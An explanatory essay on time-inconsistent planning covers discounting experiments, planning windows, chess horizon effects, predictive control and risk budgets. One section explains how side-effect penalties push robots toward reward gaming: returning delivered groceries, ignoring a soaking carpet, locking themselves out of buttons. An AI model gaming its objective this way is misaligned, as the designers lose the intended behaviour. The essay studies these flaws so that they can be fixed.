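People and other animals reverse their preferences in the direction that hyperbolic discounting predicts. *Temporal Discounting* (Holt, 2009) describes an early experiment by Green and colleagues in which pigeons pecked one of two keys to choose between a small amount of food soon and a larger amount later. Every pigeon strongly preferred the larger amount when the choice came 25 seconds before the period in which the food arrived, but strongly preferred the smaller amount when it came 5 seconds before.

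Green, Fristoe and Myerson tried something similar with people in 1994, using imaginary sums of money. Participants chose between $20 and $50, $100 and $250, or $500 and $1,250, with the larger sum always coming later. The experimenters kept the gap between the two dates fixed, for example at one year, and moved both further into the future. As the delay grew, more of the people who had preferred the smaller sum switched to the larger. But the simple hyperbola didn't fit perfectly. People discounted large sums less steeply than small ones, and for most individuals the delays at which they switched followed a curve rather than the straight line the hyperbolic formula predicts.

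Kirby and Herrnstein (1995), in *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, found reversals in 34 of 36 people, all from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as both delays shortened. A cut-off window with geometric weights inside it would produce reversals in the opposite direction, so "myopic" in that title can't refer to such a window.

To observe people breaking a plan, an experimenter has to come back later, not just ask them about different delays. The review *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* (2014) describes a study in which Read and van Leeuwen asked people to choose a healthy or an unhealthy snack for the following week, then offered them the choice again a week later. People chose the healthy snack more often in advance than on the day.

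Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, used both kinds of test and found that they often disagree. At least half of his subjects were time-consistent. About half of the others kept the same preferences when he moved both rewards further away, so present bias can't explain their changes of mind. Their preferences seem to have changed between sessions, much like those of an agent whose discount factor changes. A quarter of the consistent subjects did respond to the added delay but still kept to their choices, as would Strotz's champagne drinker, who cares about a particular date.

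*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) collects 220 estimates of β from 28 articles to measure how strong present bias is on average. All the estimates came from experiments in which people divide a budget between an earlier and a later date, at several interest rates. In most of these experiments the budget is money, but in some it is a dull task that participants must split between the two dates.

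The best single estimate of β was 0.95. For money alone it was about 0.98, which was not statistically distinguishable from no bias (β = 1), and for effort it was between 0.88 and 0.91. Researchers also seemed more likely to report results that showed present bias. Correcting for this left the estimate for money close to 1 and put the estimate for effort between 0.90 and 0.93, though one test found no clear bias even for effort.

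A later analysis of 86 studies, not limited to this type of experiment, found a stronger effect (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025, *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*). After correcting for selective reporting, it estimated β at 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972). For other rewards, β was 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857), with no sign of selective reporting. Present bias for effort was stronger than for money but weaker than for things people consume.

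Under the parcel condition, even these seemingly mild numbers can lead to procrastination. With β = 0.95, a naive agent puts off any chore more than 20 times as burdensome as a day's delay. With β = 0.9 the threshold is 10 times, and with β = 0.75 it is 4 times. Many chores exceed these thresholds because a day's delay usually does almost no harm. Individuals also vary widely around the average, and roughly half of Halevy's subjects didn't reverse their choices at all.

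### Households that plan a few years ahead

Some economists have modelled people who ignore everything beyond a planning window, mostly to study saving for retirement. Suppose a household earns 1 a year for 40 years and then lives on its savings for 20, with no interest and no discounting. If it plans over its whole life, it spends 0.67 a year and retires with savings of 13.3.

If the household plans only ten years ahead, it saves nothing for the first 31 years, because every year in its window has a wage. In the 32nd year, the first year of retirement enters the window. The household now has nine wages to spread over ten years, so it plans to spend 0.9 a year. The next year, another year without a wage enters the window, and the household cuts its spending to 0.81. It keeps cutting its spending by a tenth each year and retires with savings of about 3.5, roughly a quarter of what the long-range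 planner has.

Each year the windowed household spends less than it had planned the year before, whereas a naive present-biased household plans to save next year and then spends more than it planned. Both can retire poor, but the windowed household does so because for decades its plans didn't extend to retirement, and its late revisions reduce the shortfall.

*To Plan, or Not to Plan?* (Cottle Hunt, Neumuller and Shivdasani, 2022) reviews several models of this type. Caliendo and Aadland used one in 2007 to explain why people's spending tends to rise and then fall over their lives. In 2009 Findley and Caliendo found that a public pension can make households that plan this way better off. Both models fix the window's length in advance, and policy conclusions from such models can depend heavily on that choice.

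In Cottle Hunt and colleagues' own model, households choose how far ahead to plan, and planning further takes more effort. Young households plan about 25 years ahead on average. As they get older they choose shorter windows, because including retirement would take more effort and leave them less to spend today. They start planning for retirement only in middle age, and they reach it with just over half the wealth they would have had by planning for their whole lives. That figure depends on the model's assumptions about the effort of planning, but it shows that a short window can leave households poorer at retirement even when they choose it themselves.

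The households in this model are also time-consistent only in some periods. A household keeps to its plans when it shortens its window by one year every year, like the gardener who was moving house, but changes them when the window stays the same length. A public pension doesn't help in this model, because it earns a lower return than private savings and reduces the benefit of planning while young, so young households plan even less far ahead.

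### Patient agents that look impatient

An agent can also look hyperbolic without discounting anything. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, consider an agent that cares equally about every date but has to guess how good or bad future events will be. Its guesses are right on average, but they get noisier the further away the event is. A sensible agent therefore moves each guess towards what is normal for that kind of event, and moves it further when the guess is less reliable.

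Suppose the normal value is zero and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay. The agent's estimate of an event t days away is then, on average, the true value multiplied by

D(t) = 1 / (1 + αt),

where α is the variance of one day's noise divided by the variance of the events themselves. This is exactly the hyperbolic formula. With α = 1, the agent's average estimates of the rewards on Thursday and Friday match the hyperbolic columns of the table above. It tends to prefer the 10 from a distance and takes the 6 on Thursday.

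Their example is a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Most potholes do damage of about 1, but this one will do 4, and swerving is as bad as damage of 2. From far away, the noise in the driver's estimate of the damage has nine times the variance of damage across potholes. The driver therefore gives the estimate a weight of only one tenth, and on average expects damage of 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3. Because this is less than 2, the driver stays on course and hits the pothole. The driver makes this choice because of a poor view of the pothole, not indifference to damage a few seconds away.

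Such an agent is time-consistent because it changes its mind only in response to better information. To someone who already knows the true values, the change is predictable and so looks like a plan reversal. Gabaix and Laibson imagine a "confused social scientist" who knows those values and estimates a discount function from the agent's choices. The scientist recovers D(t) exactly but mistakes a perfectly patient agent for an impatient one.

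Whether an agent wants to restrict its later choices won't always distinguish a noisy forecaster from a hyperbolic discounter, because neither the noisy forecaster nor a naive hyperbolic discounter sees a reason to do so. A better test is to improve the agent's ability to foresee the outcome. This should make the agent more patient if its impatience comes from noise, but should have little effect if the impatience is a preference. Gabaix and Laibson cite a study by Blanchard and Hayden in which monkeys appeared to discount by 10% per second in an abstract task on a screen, but hardly at all when the same delays were part of a foraging game. They also cite an experiment in which people divided up a tedious task more patiently after an extra hour to think about it. Neither result rules out a real preference for the present, and Gabaix and Laibson say that noise and such a preference can operate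 at once.

Noisy forecasts can also make an agent look as if it plans over a window. If forecasts are useless beyond ten days, a patient agent's plans won't respond to specific events on day eleven. But the agent still expects that day to have its normal value, which is zero only if good and bad events balance out. A windowed agent with no terminal value gives that day no weight, like a grid operator whose plan leaves out ordinary electricity demand.

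The three kinds of agent behave differently when there is no uncertainty. Suppose an agent knows that a harm of 10 will arrive in five days and that it can prevent the harm only by acting today. A patient agent will accept a loss of up to 10 to prevent it, however bad its forecasts normally are. A hyperbolic discounter with κ = 1 will accept a loss of up to 1.67, and an agent with a three-day window and no terminal value will accept no loss at all.

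## When does the agent push harm past the end of its window?

An agent that does nothing to prevent a harm beyond its window may still give up a lot to move a nearer harm past the window's end. Suppose a borrower has to repay 10 on Friday. The lender will postpone the due date by one day for a fee of 1, but only if the borrower asks exactly four days before the due date. The borrower plans over five days with γ = 0.95.

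On Monday, Friday is the last day in the window, and a repayment that day counts as 0.95⁴ × 10 = 8.15. The fee costs 1 and moves the debt to Saturday, which has no weight, so the borrower pays it. The borrower doesn't plan to pay another, because a second fee on Tuesday would add 0.95 to the plan's cost and change nothing else in the window.

On Tuesday, Saturday enters the window. The debt is four days away again, so the borrower pays another fee, and does the same every day after that. After ten days the borrower has paid 10 in fees and still owes 10. If this goes on forever, the discounted fees add up to 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20.

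A borrower with the same γ and no window would repay on Friday. Waiting a day would lower the debt's weighted cost from 8.15 to 7.74, but the fee would bring the total to 8.74.

### What a delay is worth

More generally, suppose a harm of size h is m steps away, inside the window, and the agent can pay c now to delay it by d steps. If the harm would still be inside the window after the delay, the agent pays when

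c < γ^m × (1 − γ^d) × h,

which is also the most that one delay is worth to an agent with no window. If the delay takes the harm out of the window, the agent pays when

c < γ^m × h.

For the borrower, the first limit is 0.41 and the second is 8.15, so the window makes a day's delay look about 20 times as valuable as it is. At any price between the two limits, the borrower pays more for the delay than it is worth.

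Deferral can be the right choice. If the same fee bought ten days instead of one, the delay would be worth 3.27 even to a borrower with no window, and both borrowers would pay. A single bad deferral also does little damage. If the lender allowed only one, the windowed borrower would lose 0.59 (8.74 minus 8.15). The loss becomes large because the lender repeats the offer every day.

The loss can be even larger if the harm grows while the agent puts it off. Suppose each postponement adds 5% to the debt. This makes the borrower more eager to pay the fee, because the debt inside the window grows and the fee doesn't. If the lender withdraws the offer after 20 postponements, the borrower owes 26.5.

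A slightly longer window doesn't help. With six days in view, the borrower plans to pay the fee on both Monday and Tuesday, moving the debt out of the window for 1.95. A longer window helps only when the fees needed to keep the debt out of it cost more than the debt. With 14 days, ten fees cost 8.03, and the borrower still keeps paying the fee forever. With 15 days, eleven fees would cost 8.62, so the borrower repays on Friday. A borrower with a window of four days or fewer also repays on Friday, because the debt is still out of view on the only day when the lender would postpone it.

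### The doomed bishop

Early chess programs also gave up material to delay losses. Berliner (1973) named this the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*. These programs searched to a fixed depth and then scored the position, mostly by counting pieces and checking for captures.

*Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) gives an example in which White is bound to lose a bishop, because Black can trap it by advancing a pawn. The program searches three plies deep (a ply is one move by one player). If White retreats the bishop at once, Black's pawn advances within the search, and the program finds that the bishop is lost. If White first pushes a pawn that Black has to capture, the search ends just after the bishop retreats and the bishop looks safe, so the program gives up the pawn.

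On the program's next turn the bishop is still in danger, so the program looks for something else to give up that is worth less than a bishop. Berliner had watched programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind. They did worse than the borrower in one respect, because a program eventually runs out of things to sacrifice and loses the bishop as well.

One remedy at the time was to search the chosen line two plies further to check that the danger had passed. Berliner says that this catches one-move threats but not longer ones, and that moving the horizon is not an adequate cure. He blames the program's terminal value, the scoring at the end of the search, which counted captures but not attacks on trapped pieces.

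He also describes the reverse mistake, in which a program takes a gain too early. In one position, White can push a pawn at once and win a knight for it. Two quiet bishop moves first would guarantee that the pawn becomes a queen, but a three-ply search doesn't reach that far, so the program pushes the pawn at once and wins only the knight.

### The workshop that never opens

The borrower and the chess program each face a single large loss. A routine with good and bad days can also lead an agent to put things off. Müller and Grüne, in *Economic model predictive control without terminal constraints*, give an example with three states and four possible moves, which we can picture as a workshop.

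A workshop costs 1 a day while it stands idle. Starting it up takes a day and also costs 1. Once running, it alternates between a cheap day at 0.8 and an expensive day at 1.1, and it can't stop. Running costs 0.95 a day on average, so in the long run it is better than standing idle. The manager plans over three days without discounting.

| Plan | First day | Second day | Third day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
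| Start now | 1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| Wait a day, then start | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Stay idle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The best plan is to wait a day, because the first expensive day then falls just outside the window. The next morning the manager faces the same table and waits again, so the workshop never opens and costs 1 a day forever instead of 0.95.

Unlike Lattimore and Hutter's endless delay, this one doesn't need a reward that keeps growing, and a longer window doesn't prevent it. When the window's length is odd, a plan to start now ends on an expensive day and a plan to wait a day ends on a cheap one, and the plan to wait is always cheaper by 0.1. When the length is even, the manager starts at once, so a manager who looks two days ahead does better than one who looks 101 days ahead.

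Discounting limits this. With γ = 0.95, the manager waits forever at odd window lengths up to 21 days but starts at once when the window is 23 days or longer, because the last day then has too little weight to matter.

Müller and Grüne's second example shows that the running costs needn't alternate. Suppose that running costs 0.9 every day, but on every second running day the manager can skip maintenance, which lowers that day's cost to 0.5 and raises the next day's to 10. With a four-day window, starting now costs 3.7. Waiting a day costs 3.4, because the manager can then plan to skip maintenance on the last day of the window, and the cost of 10 falls on the day after. The same happens at every even window length from four upwards. The manager waits every day, so the workshop never opens and maintenance is never skipped.

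### Carrying out more of each plan

In both examples, the workshop opens if the manager carries out two days of each plan before making a new one. In the first example, the manager waits a day and then starts, as planned, and the workshop runs from then on. The mistake leaves the workshop idle for one day.

Müller and Grüne prove a general version. If the best long-run routine repeats every P steps, the agent should carry out P steps of each plan. Under some further conditions, its average cost then approaches that of the best routine as the window gets longer. The agent needs to know only the routine's length.

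The agent can get the same result while re-planning at every step, which lets it respond to surprises. It shortens the window by one step each time until it has taken P steps, then returns to the full length. On the second day, the manager plans over only two days, and starting costs 1.8, while waiting costs 2. The plan's end date stays the same, as it did for the gardener who was moving house.

The borrower with a five-day window would also benefit from carrying out two days at a time. The borrower pays the fee on Monday and, as planned, pays nothing on Tuesday. By Wednesday it is too late to give four days' notice, so the borrower repays on Saturday, at a total cost of 8.74 instead of 20. But with a six-day window, the plan has fees on both of its first two days, so after carrying them out the borrower is in the same position as before and keeps paying fees forever. This borrower would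 have to carry out three days at a time. Carrying out more days at a time works only if the agent reaches the point in the plan where it stops deferring.

### Bad endings that never happen

Many plans end badly without doing harm. In Grüne's example of the doubling quantity, the quantity climbed back to its upper limit in the last few steps of every plan, but its actual path settled close to zero.

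The size of the remaining error is easy to work out. If the quantity must stay between −a and a, and the window has H steps, the quantity settles at

3 × 2^H × a / (4^H + 2).

With a = 0.5, this is 0.33 for a window of two steps, 0.047 for five and 0.0015 for ten. From about five steps on, each extra step roughly halves the distance from zero. The long-run effort grows with the square of the push, so each extra step cuts it to about a quarter.

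The ending has little influence because the quantity doubles at every step. A gap of 0.5 after five doublings starts as a gap of 0.016. The controller can therefore plan a very different ending by slightly changing its first push, and it carries out only that first push.

Grüne, Höger and Link (2025), in *Cost design for predictive controllers*, give the example of an investor who produces 5 × x^0.34 from capital x at each step, consumes part of it and reinvests the rest as the next step's capital. The investor wants to maximize the undiscounted sum of the logarithms of consumption. Since capital left over at the end of the window adds nothing to this sum, every plan ends with the investor consuming everything. One step later, there would be no capital and therefore no output to consume.

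The problem has an exact solution, so we can calculate what happens in the long run if the investor keeps re-planning.

| Window | Share of output reinvested | Long-run capital | Long-run consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 steps | 25.4% | 1.43 | 4.22 |
| 3 steps | 31.3% | 1.97 | 4.33 |
| 5 steps | 33.7% | 2.20 | 4.34 |
| Unlimited | 34.0% | 2.23 | 4.34 |

With a window of two or more steps, the investor always plans to consume everything at the last step but never does, because it re-plans before reaching that step. Even with a two-step window, the investor loses less than 3% of the best possible long-run consumption. With a one-step window, the last step of the plan is also the first, so the investor consumes everything immediately.

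### The turnpike property

In these two examples, a long plan moves quickly towards the best steady state, stays near it for most of the window and leaves it towards the end. Economists call this the turnpike property, a name Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow coined in a 1958 book. A turnpike is an American toll road, and the fastest route for a long journey usually joins it early and leaves it near the destination.

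Grüne proves that plans have this property if departures from the best steady state are expensive in a particular sense. Let ℓ* be the cost per step of staying in that state. The condition is that we can assign a stored value S(x) to every state x, within fixed limits, so that every possible step satisfies

cost + S(x) − S(next state) ≥ ℓ* + penalty,

where the penalty is zero at the best state and grows with the distance from it. So a step can cost less than ℓ* only if the agent is using up some of its store. For the investor, the store is 0.23 times the capital. Control theorists call the condition strict dissipativity.

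When the inequality is summed over a plan of N steps, the stored values cancel except for the first and the last, which together contribute at most a constant C. If the plan's total cost is at most N × ℓ* + D, the penalties add up to at most D + C. Each step further than some chosen distance from the best state adds at least a certain penalty p, so the plan can include at most (D + C)/p such steps. This limit doesn't depend on N, so it is the same for a plan of 1,000 steps as for a plan of 100.

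The turnpike property alone doesn't make the actual path good. The agent must also be able to reach the best state from wherever it starts, and once it is close, small differences in position must barely affect how good the rest of the plan is. The workshop doesn't meet this last condition. Its long plans spend most of their time in the best routine, but being one day ahead or behind in that routine changes which day falls at the end of the window. When the best routine is a steady state, every day is the same, so this problem doesn't arise.

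Grüne and colleagues show that when all the conditions hold, the agent loses at most a small amount per step compared with the best path over an unlimited future, and this loss shrinks to zero as the window gets longer. The losses still add up over time, because the agent settles near the best state but usually not exactly in it.

Breiten and Pfeiffer (2018) prove in *On the Turnpike Property and the Receding-Horizon Method* that the error shrinks exponentially for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, provided the agent uses a suitable terminal value. Their error bound gets worse if the agent carries out more of each plan before re-planning, because it then uses steps closer to the plan's end. Carrying out more of each plan helps the workshop manager but could therefore harm an agent heading for a steady state.

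### When the window is too short for the turnpike

The window has to be long enough for the agent to reach the best state and benefit from it within a single plan. The borrower's best state is to be free of debt, but no plan with a window of 5 to 14 days reaches it.

Grüne and colleagues met this problem when they designed a controller to start up a gas and steam power plant. The natural aim is to burn as little fuel as possible before the plant is ready. This measure is the same whether the plant is nearly ready or far from it, so nothing in a short plan guides the controller towards the finish. Planning over a window long enough to solve this was too slow to do in real time. They therefore calculated the best start-up in advance and had the controller stay close to it, which required a window of only a few minutes. The plants reached the desired load about 40% faster than with a conventional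 start-up and used about 40% less fuel.

Some problems need only a very short window. In *Using Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Dynamic Decision Problems in Economics*, Grüne, Semmler and Stieler (2015) give the investor a discount factor of 0.95 and a window of ten steps, and find a loss of about 0.00000001. A general bound based on discounting alone is too loose to be useful here, because payoffs ten steps ahead still have a weight of about 0.6 (0.95¹⁰). The loss is small because of the turnpike, and because the end of the plan is always nine steps away.

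Another of their models, of a firm deciding how much to invest, has two steady states, with capital of about 0.5 and about 4.2. The better one to aim for depends on where the firm starts. With a window of 10 steps, the firm always ends up small, even from starting points where it would do better to grow. With 35 steps it grows from some of those points, and with 50 its choices match the long-run solution. Growing costs money early and pays off later, so a short window includes more of the cost than of the benefit. The firm with the 10-step window loses far more than the small error near a turnpike, because it heads for the wrong state and stays there.

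### Harm that comes into view too late

An agent can defer a harm only if it sees the harm while it can still do something about it. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, and its controller can see 30 metres of road. The car needs 40 metres to stop, so when a fallen tree comes into view, it is too late to stop before reaching it.

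A car travelling at speed v with maximum braking b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, that is 40 metres. The tree comes into view 30 metres ahead, so although the controller brakes as hard as it can, the car hits the tree at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 30) = 10 metres per second.

As with the cart and the wall, planning more often wouldn't help. The mistake was driving at 20 metres per second with 30 metres of visible road, when the highest safe speed was 17.3. The distance the car needs to see also grows with the square of its speed, so at 30 metres per second it would need to see 90 metres ahead.

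Control engineers call a controller recursively feasible if taking the first step of an allowed plan always leaves it with another allowed plan. This car's controller isn't recursively feasible, because when the tree is 31 metres away, driving on at full speed breaks no rule that the controller can check, but a moment later every possible plan ends in a crash. The controller would be recursively feasible if it had a terminal constraint requiring every plan to leave the car able to stop within the road it can see.

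The turnpike results don't cover this kind of failure. Grüne assumes that the agent can stay within its limits forever from every allowed state, and the power-plant paper by Grüne and colleagues makes a similar assumption. So the results guarantee small losses only if the agent can't enter a state it is unable to escape.

An agent can also combine the two mistakes. Suppose the controller plans 1.5 seconds ahead, which is 30 metres at full speed, and its objective penalises braking. It re-plans continuously and always chooses the gentlest steady braking that avoids a crash within those 1.5 seconds. At first it brakes very lightly, just enough to keep the crash outside the window. By the time it needs full braking, the tree is 23 metres away and the car is still travelling at 19 metres per second. It hits the tree at about 11.5 metres per second, compared with 10 if it had braked fully as soon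 as the tree entered its window. To stop in time, a controller that brakes fully at that point needs a window of 2 seconds, while the gentle one needs about 2.6 seconds.

### Which planned deferrals happen?

The investor's ruin and the borrower's debt both lie at the edge of the window, but only the debt has a fixed date. The investor plans to consume all the capital on the last day of the window, so the ruin moves one step later every time the window moves. The debt comes closer every day unless the borrower acts. Eventually, postponing it has to be the first step of a plan, which is the step the agent carries out.

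This is still true if the deferral starts out late in the plan. Suppose the lender now needs only one day's notice. On Monday the borrower plans to pay the fee on Thursday, the last possible day, and pays nothing yet. By Thursday, keeping the debt out of the window takes four fees, one a day until Sunday, at a weighted cost of 3.71, compared with 9.5 for repaying on Friday. So the borrower pays the fee on Thursday and every day after. Carrying out two, three or four days of each plan doesn't help, because the only day without a fee is the fifth.

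Endless deferral requires two conditions besides a harm with a date. The first step must leave the agent facing much the same choice as before, as the fee does for the borrower and the idle day does for the manager. Keeping the harm out of view for the whole window must also be less bad for the agent than the harm itself. If either condition fails, the agent may defer a few times but eventually stops.

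The harm in the workshop has no fixed date, because the first expensive day always comes two days after the manager starts. The manager keeps waiting because the end of the window affects the first decision and that effect stays at 0.1 however long the window is. In the doubling example, the effect on the first push roughly halves with every extra step. So one way to test an agent is to lengthen its window and see whether its first action changes. The test should use both odd and even lengths, since a manager whose window grew two days at a time, from 3 to 5 to 7, would wait every time.

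Reading the agent's plans is a less reliable test. All of the investor's plans end in ruin, but the investor does well. The borrower who must give four days' notice and plans five days ahead never plans to pay more than a single fee of 1.

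## What happens when harm is measured afresh at every step?

A factory has a daily cap on the waste it tips into a lake. If the manager resets the baseline every day, comparing the lake each evening with the lake that morning, the day's damage always looks small, however dirty the water already is. If the manager resets the allowance, so that yesterday's waste doesn't count against today's cap, the allowance never runs out. Both problems can arise even if the harm falls within the planning window and the manager knows exactly when the fish will die.

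### Three baselines

AI researchers have studied restarting baselines in penalties for side effects, which are meant to stop an agent from breaking things on the way to its goal. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent the following score at each step:

reward − w × (difference between the present state and the baseline state),

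where w sets how much side effects matter. They compare three baselines:

- The initial-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent started.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it started.
- The stepwise-inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action. It takes everything the agent did earlier as given.

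Suppose a household robot gets a reward for bringing home groceries. It has to open the front door to go out, and if it leaves the door open, rain will soak the hall carpet an hour later. Meanwhile, a child is eating a sandwich in the kitchen.

| Baseline | The child's sandwich | The open door and the carpet | The groceries, once delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | robot gains by taking it away | robot gains by shutting the door | robot gains by returning them |
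| Inaction | robot leaves it alone | robot gains by shutting the door | robot gains by returning them |
| Stepwise inaction | robot leaves it alone | robot gains nothing by shutting the door | robot leaves them in the kitchen |

With the initial-state baseline, the robot is penalized for every change in the house, including the sandwich a child ate. With the inaction baseline, it isn't penalized for the sandwich, because the child would have eaten it anyway. But the robot is still penalized at every step for having groceries in the kitchen, so once it has collected its reward, it does better to carry them back to the shop. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

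With the stepwise baseline, the robot incurs a penalty for the groceries only once, when it puts them down. But it also incurs only one penalty for opening the door. From then on the door is open whether the robot acts or not, so when the rain comes in, the wet carpet is part of the baseline and the robot incurs no penalty for it.

To catch such delayed harm, Krakovna and colleagues compare two futures at each step. In one, the robot takes its action and then does nothing, and in the other it does nothing from the start. If the action is opening the door, the carpet gets wet in the first future and stays dry in the second, so the robot is penalized for the wet carpet when it opens the door.

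This still gives the robot no reason to shut the door. If damage to the carpet carries a penalty of 5 and the shopping trip is worth 8, the robot opens the door, takes the penalty and goes out. Shutting the door would save the carpet, but the robot wouldn't get the 5 back. If the penalty counts improvements as well as damage, shutting the door would add another 5. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) gives a similar door example and a more serious one. A car that has accelerated keeps going if the agent does nothing, so an agent with the stepwise baseline has no incentive to brake for a pedestrian at a red light.

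Experiments in small grid worlds produced the predicted behaviour. In one, the agent received a reward of 50 for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. Five of the eight versions of the penalty led the agent to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt when used with the inaction baseline, but none did with the stepwise baseline. In another experiment, two of the three ways of measuring the difference led an agent with the initial-state baseline to take a dish of sushi from a hungry diner. The researchers built these worlds to expose bad incentives, and the agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, so the results don't show how often a practical system would behave this way.

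The designer can keep the inaction baseline without the offsetting by rewarding the robot for as long as the groceries are in the kitchen, so that returning them loses the reward. Another option is to restart the baseline only when the robot earns a reward. The robot then has a reason to shut the door on its way out, but anything it hasn't repaired by the time it delivers the groceries becomes part of the new baseline.

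### Paying to restrict later choices

Armstrong (2020), in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, argues that these penalties make an agent time-inconsistent, meaning that it would give up some reward now to restrict what it can do later.

In his example, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button. Its penalty depends on how much each action changes its ability to reach a red button, which it has no reason to press. From n steps away, that ability is γⁿ. The direct route to the blue button starts seven steps from the red one, passes within three steps of it and ends seven steps away. A detour avoids the red button but takes the robot 30 steps away from it and back. The penalty counts both increases and decreases in this ability, so the robot is penalized on either route.

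Armstrong's robot can temporarily block one of its own directions of movement. The arithmetic is simpler if it can instead lock itself out of the red button permanently. The totals below assume γ = 0.9, a reward of 1, and no discounting of the reward or the penalties.

| Plan | Reward minus penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 1 − 2 × (γ³ − γ⁷) | 0.50 |
| Detour | 1 − 2 × (γ⁷ − γ³⁰) | 0.13 |
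| Lock, then direct route | 1 − γ⁷ | 0.52 |

After locking itself out, the robot can't reach the red button from anywhere, so walking past it changes nothing. The robot would therefore give up as much as 0.02 for the lock. A sophisticated procrastinator accepts a loss to stop a later self from doing something tempting, whereas Armstrong's robot does so to remove an option it would never use, because the penalty depends on having that option.

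The other two baselines create the same incentive. With either of them, the robot in the comparison stands still, seven steps from the red button. The real robot incurs a penalty whenever it comes closer than that, and could avoid the penalty by making sure it couldn't reach the button in fewer than seven steps.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the problem comes from what the model leaves out of the state. The penalty makes the robot's score a function of its current situation and action, and agents with such scores are normally time-consistent. Armstrong's example seems to be an exception because the lock isn't part of the modelled world. If the state includes whether the lock is on, the robot is an ordinary agent that prefers the lock on. But its score then depends on whether it has restricted itself, which its designers presumably didn't want.

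In a follow-up on 9 July 2020, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Armstrong attributed the inconsistency to optimisation over the agent's own policies rather than to the restarting baseline. The robot's ability to reach the red button is measured by the best result it could get from any course of action, so removing some of its actions can lower that ability. A penalty for wet carpets doesn't depend on a best possible result, so the robot couldn't reduce it by giving up an option it would never use.

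A robot with the lock in its state has a badly designed objective, but it is time-consistent by Lattimore and Hutter's definition because it plans to use the lock and then uses it, without ever changing its plan.

### One per cent at a time

Suppose a delivery drone's controller accepts a 1% chance of an accident in each window, without counting the risk it took in earlier windows. If the windows don't overlap and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident in 100 windows is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. It is about 10% after 10 windows and 99% after 500.

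The total risk depends on whether the risks in different windows are independent. If the only danger is a hidden fault that would show up in the first window, the total risk stays at 1% however many windows follow. If at most one accident can happen, with a 1% chance of it happening in each of the 100 windows, the total risk is 100%.

A receding-horizon agent's windows overlap, so a 1% limit on each plan can lead to very different total risks over 100 steps. If every plan takes the whole 1% in its first step, the total is 63%. If every plan spreads the risk evenly over ten steps, the total is about 10%. If every plan leaves the risk to its last step, the agent never reaches that step and the total is zero. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) makes the related criticism that a common type of safety limit doesn't guarantee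 the safety of the whole actual path, because it applies to each moment of the predicted path separately.

One remedy is to divide the total allowed risk equally among the steps. A 1% limit allows each step a risk of 0.01% over 100 steps, or 0.0001% over 10,000. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, point out that this becomes very conservative on long missions. A drone that is dangerously close to a wall at one step is usually still close at the next, so adding up the risks of each step counts the same danger several times.

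Wang and Gros prefer to limit the risk of the whole mission and carry it forward when re-planning. Suppose the first plan is 99% safe, but halfway through, a gust leaves the drone in a place from which the rest of the plan is only 95% safe. A controller that required 99% again might find no acceptable plan. They instead require each new plan to be about as safe, from the present state, as the old plan would be. If each new plan is at least that safe, the whole mission remains at least 99% safe, because the original 99% already averages over good and bad luck. Their proof covers a plan that always runs to the end of the mission, and they leave the moving window to later work.

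*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) applies a running risk budget to agents built on language models. Before each step, the system compares the step's estimated risk with the remaining budget. If the risk is less than what remains, the agent takes the step. If the two are equal, the agent takes the step and then stops. If the risk is greater, the system blocks the step and has the agent choose another.

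The same problem arises when many agents act at once. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates fifty purchasing agents that can each spend up to $50,000 on an order, for a company willing to risk $250,000 in total. When a price alert prompted them all to buy, every order was within its own limit, but the total risk averaged 2.4 times what the company would accept. A shared running account kept the total within the limit in all 300 runs. But this account also restarts each time the company refills the budget. Short intervals between refills limit sudden bursts of spending, while long ones limit slow accumulation.

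### When a limit on total risk reverses the plan

Planners often rely on Bellman's principle of optimality, which holds that the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal from any point the plan reaches. This lets them work backwards from the end, one step at a time. The principle can fail when a plan must keep total risk under a limit.

*A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) illustrates this with an example from Moshe Haviv. Someone has a 10% chance of winning a lottery and afterwards will either squander money or save it. They want as much satisfaction as possible, with no more than a 30% chance of going bankrupt.

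| Result and choice | Satisfaction | Chance of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Win and squander | 50 | 100% |
| Win and save | 30 | 5% |
| Lose and squander | 20 | 40% |
| Lose and save | 10 | 20% |

Before the draw, the best plan is to squander after a win and save after a loss. The chance of bankruptcy is then 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 20% = 28%, and the average satisfaction is 14. But if the person wins and applies the 30% limit afresh, squandering breaks the limit, so they save. This change lowers the average satisfaction to 12.

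The plan already covered the possibility of a win, so the win isn't new information in the relevant sense. Before the draw, the chance of winning was 10%, so a certain bankruptcy after winning added only 10 percentage points to the total risk. When the risk is measured again after the win, that same bankruptcy counts as 100%.

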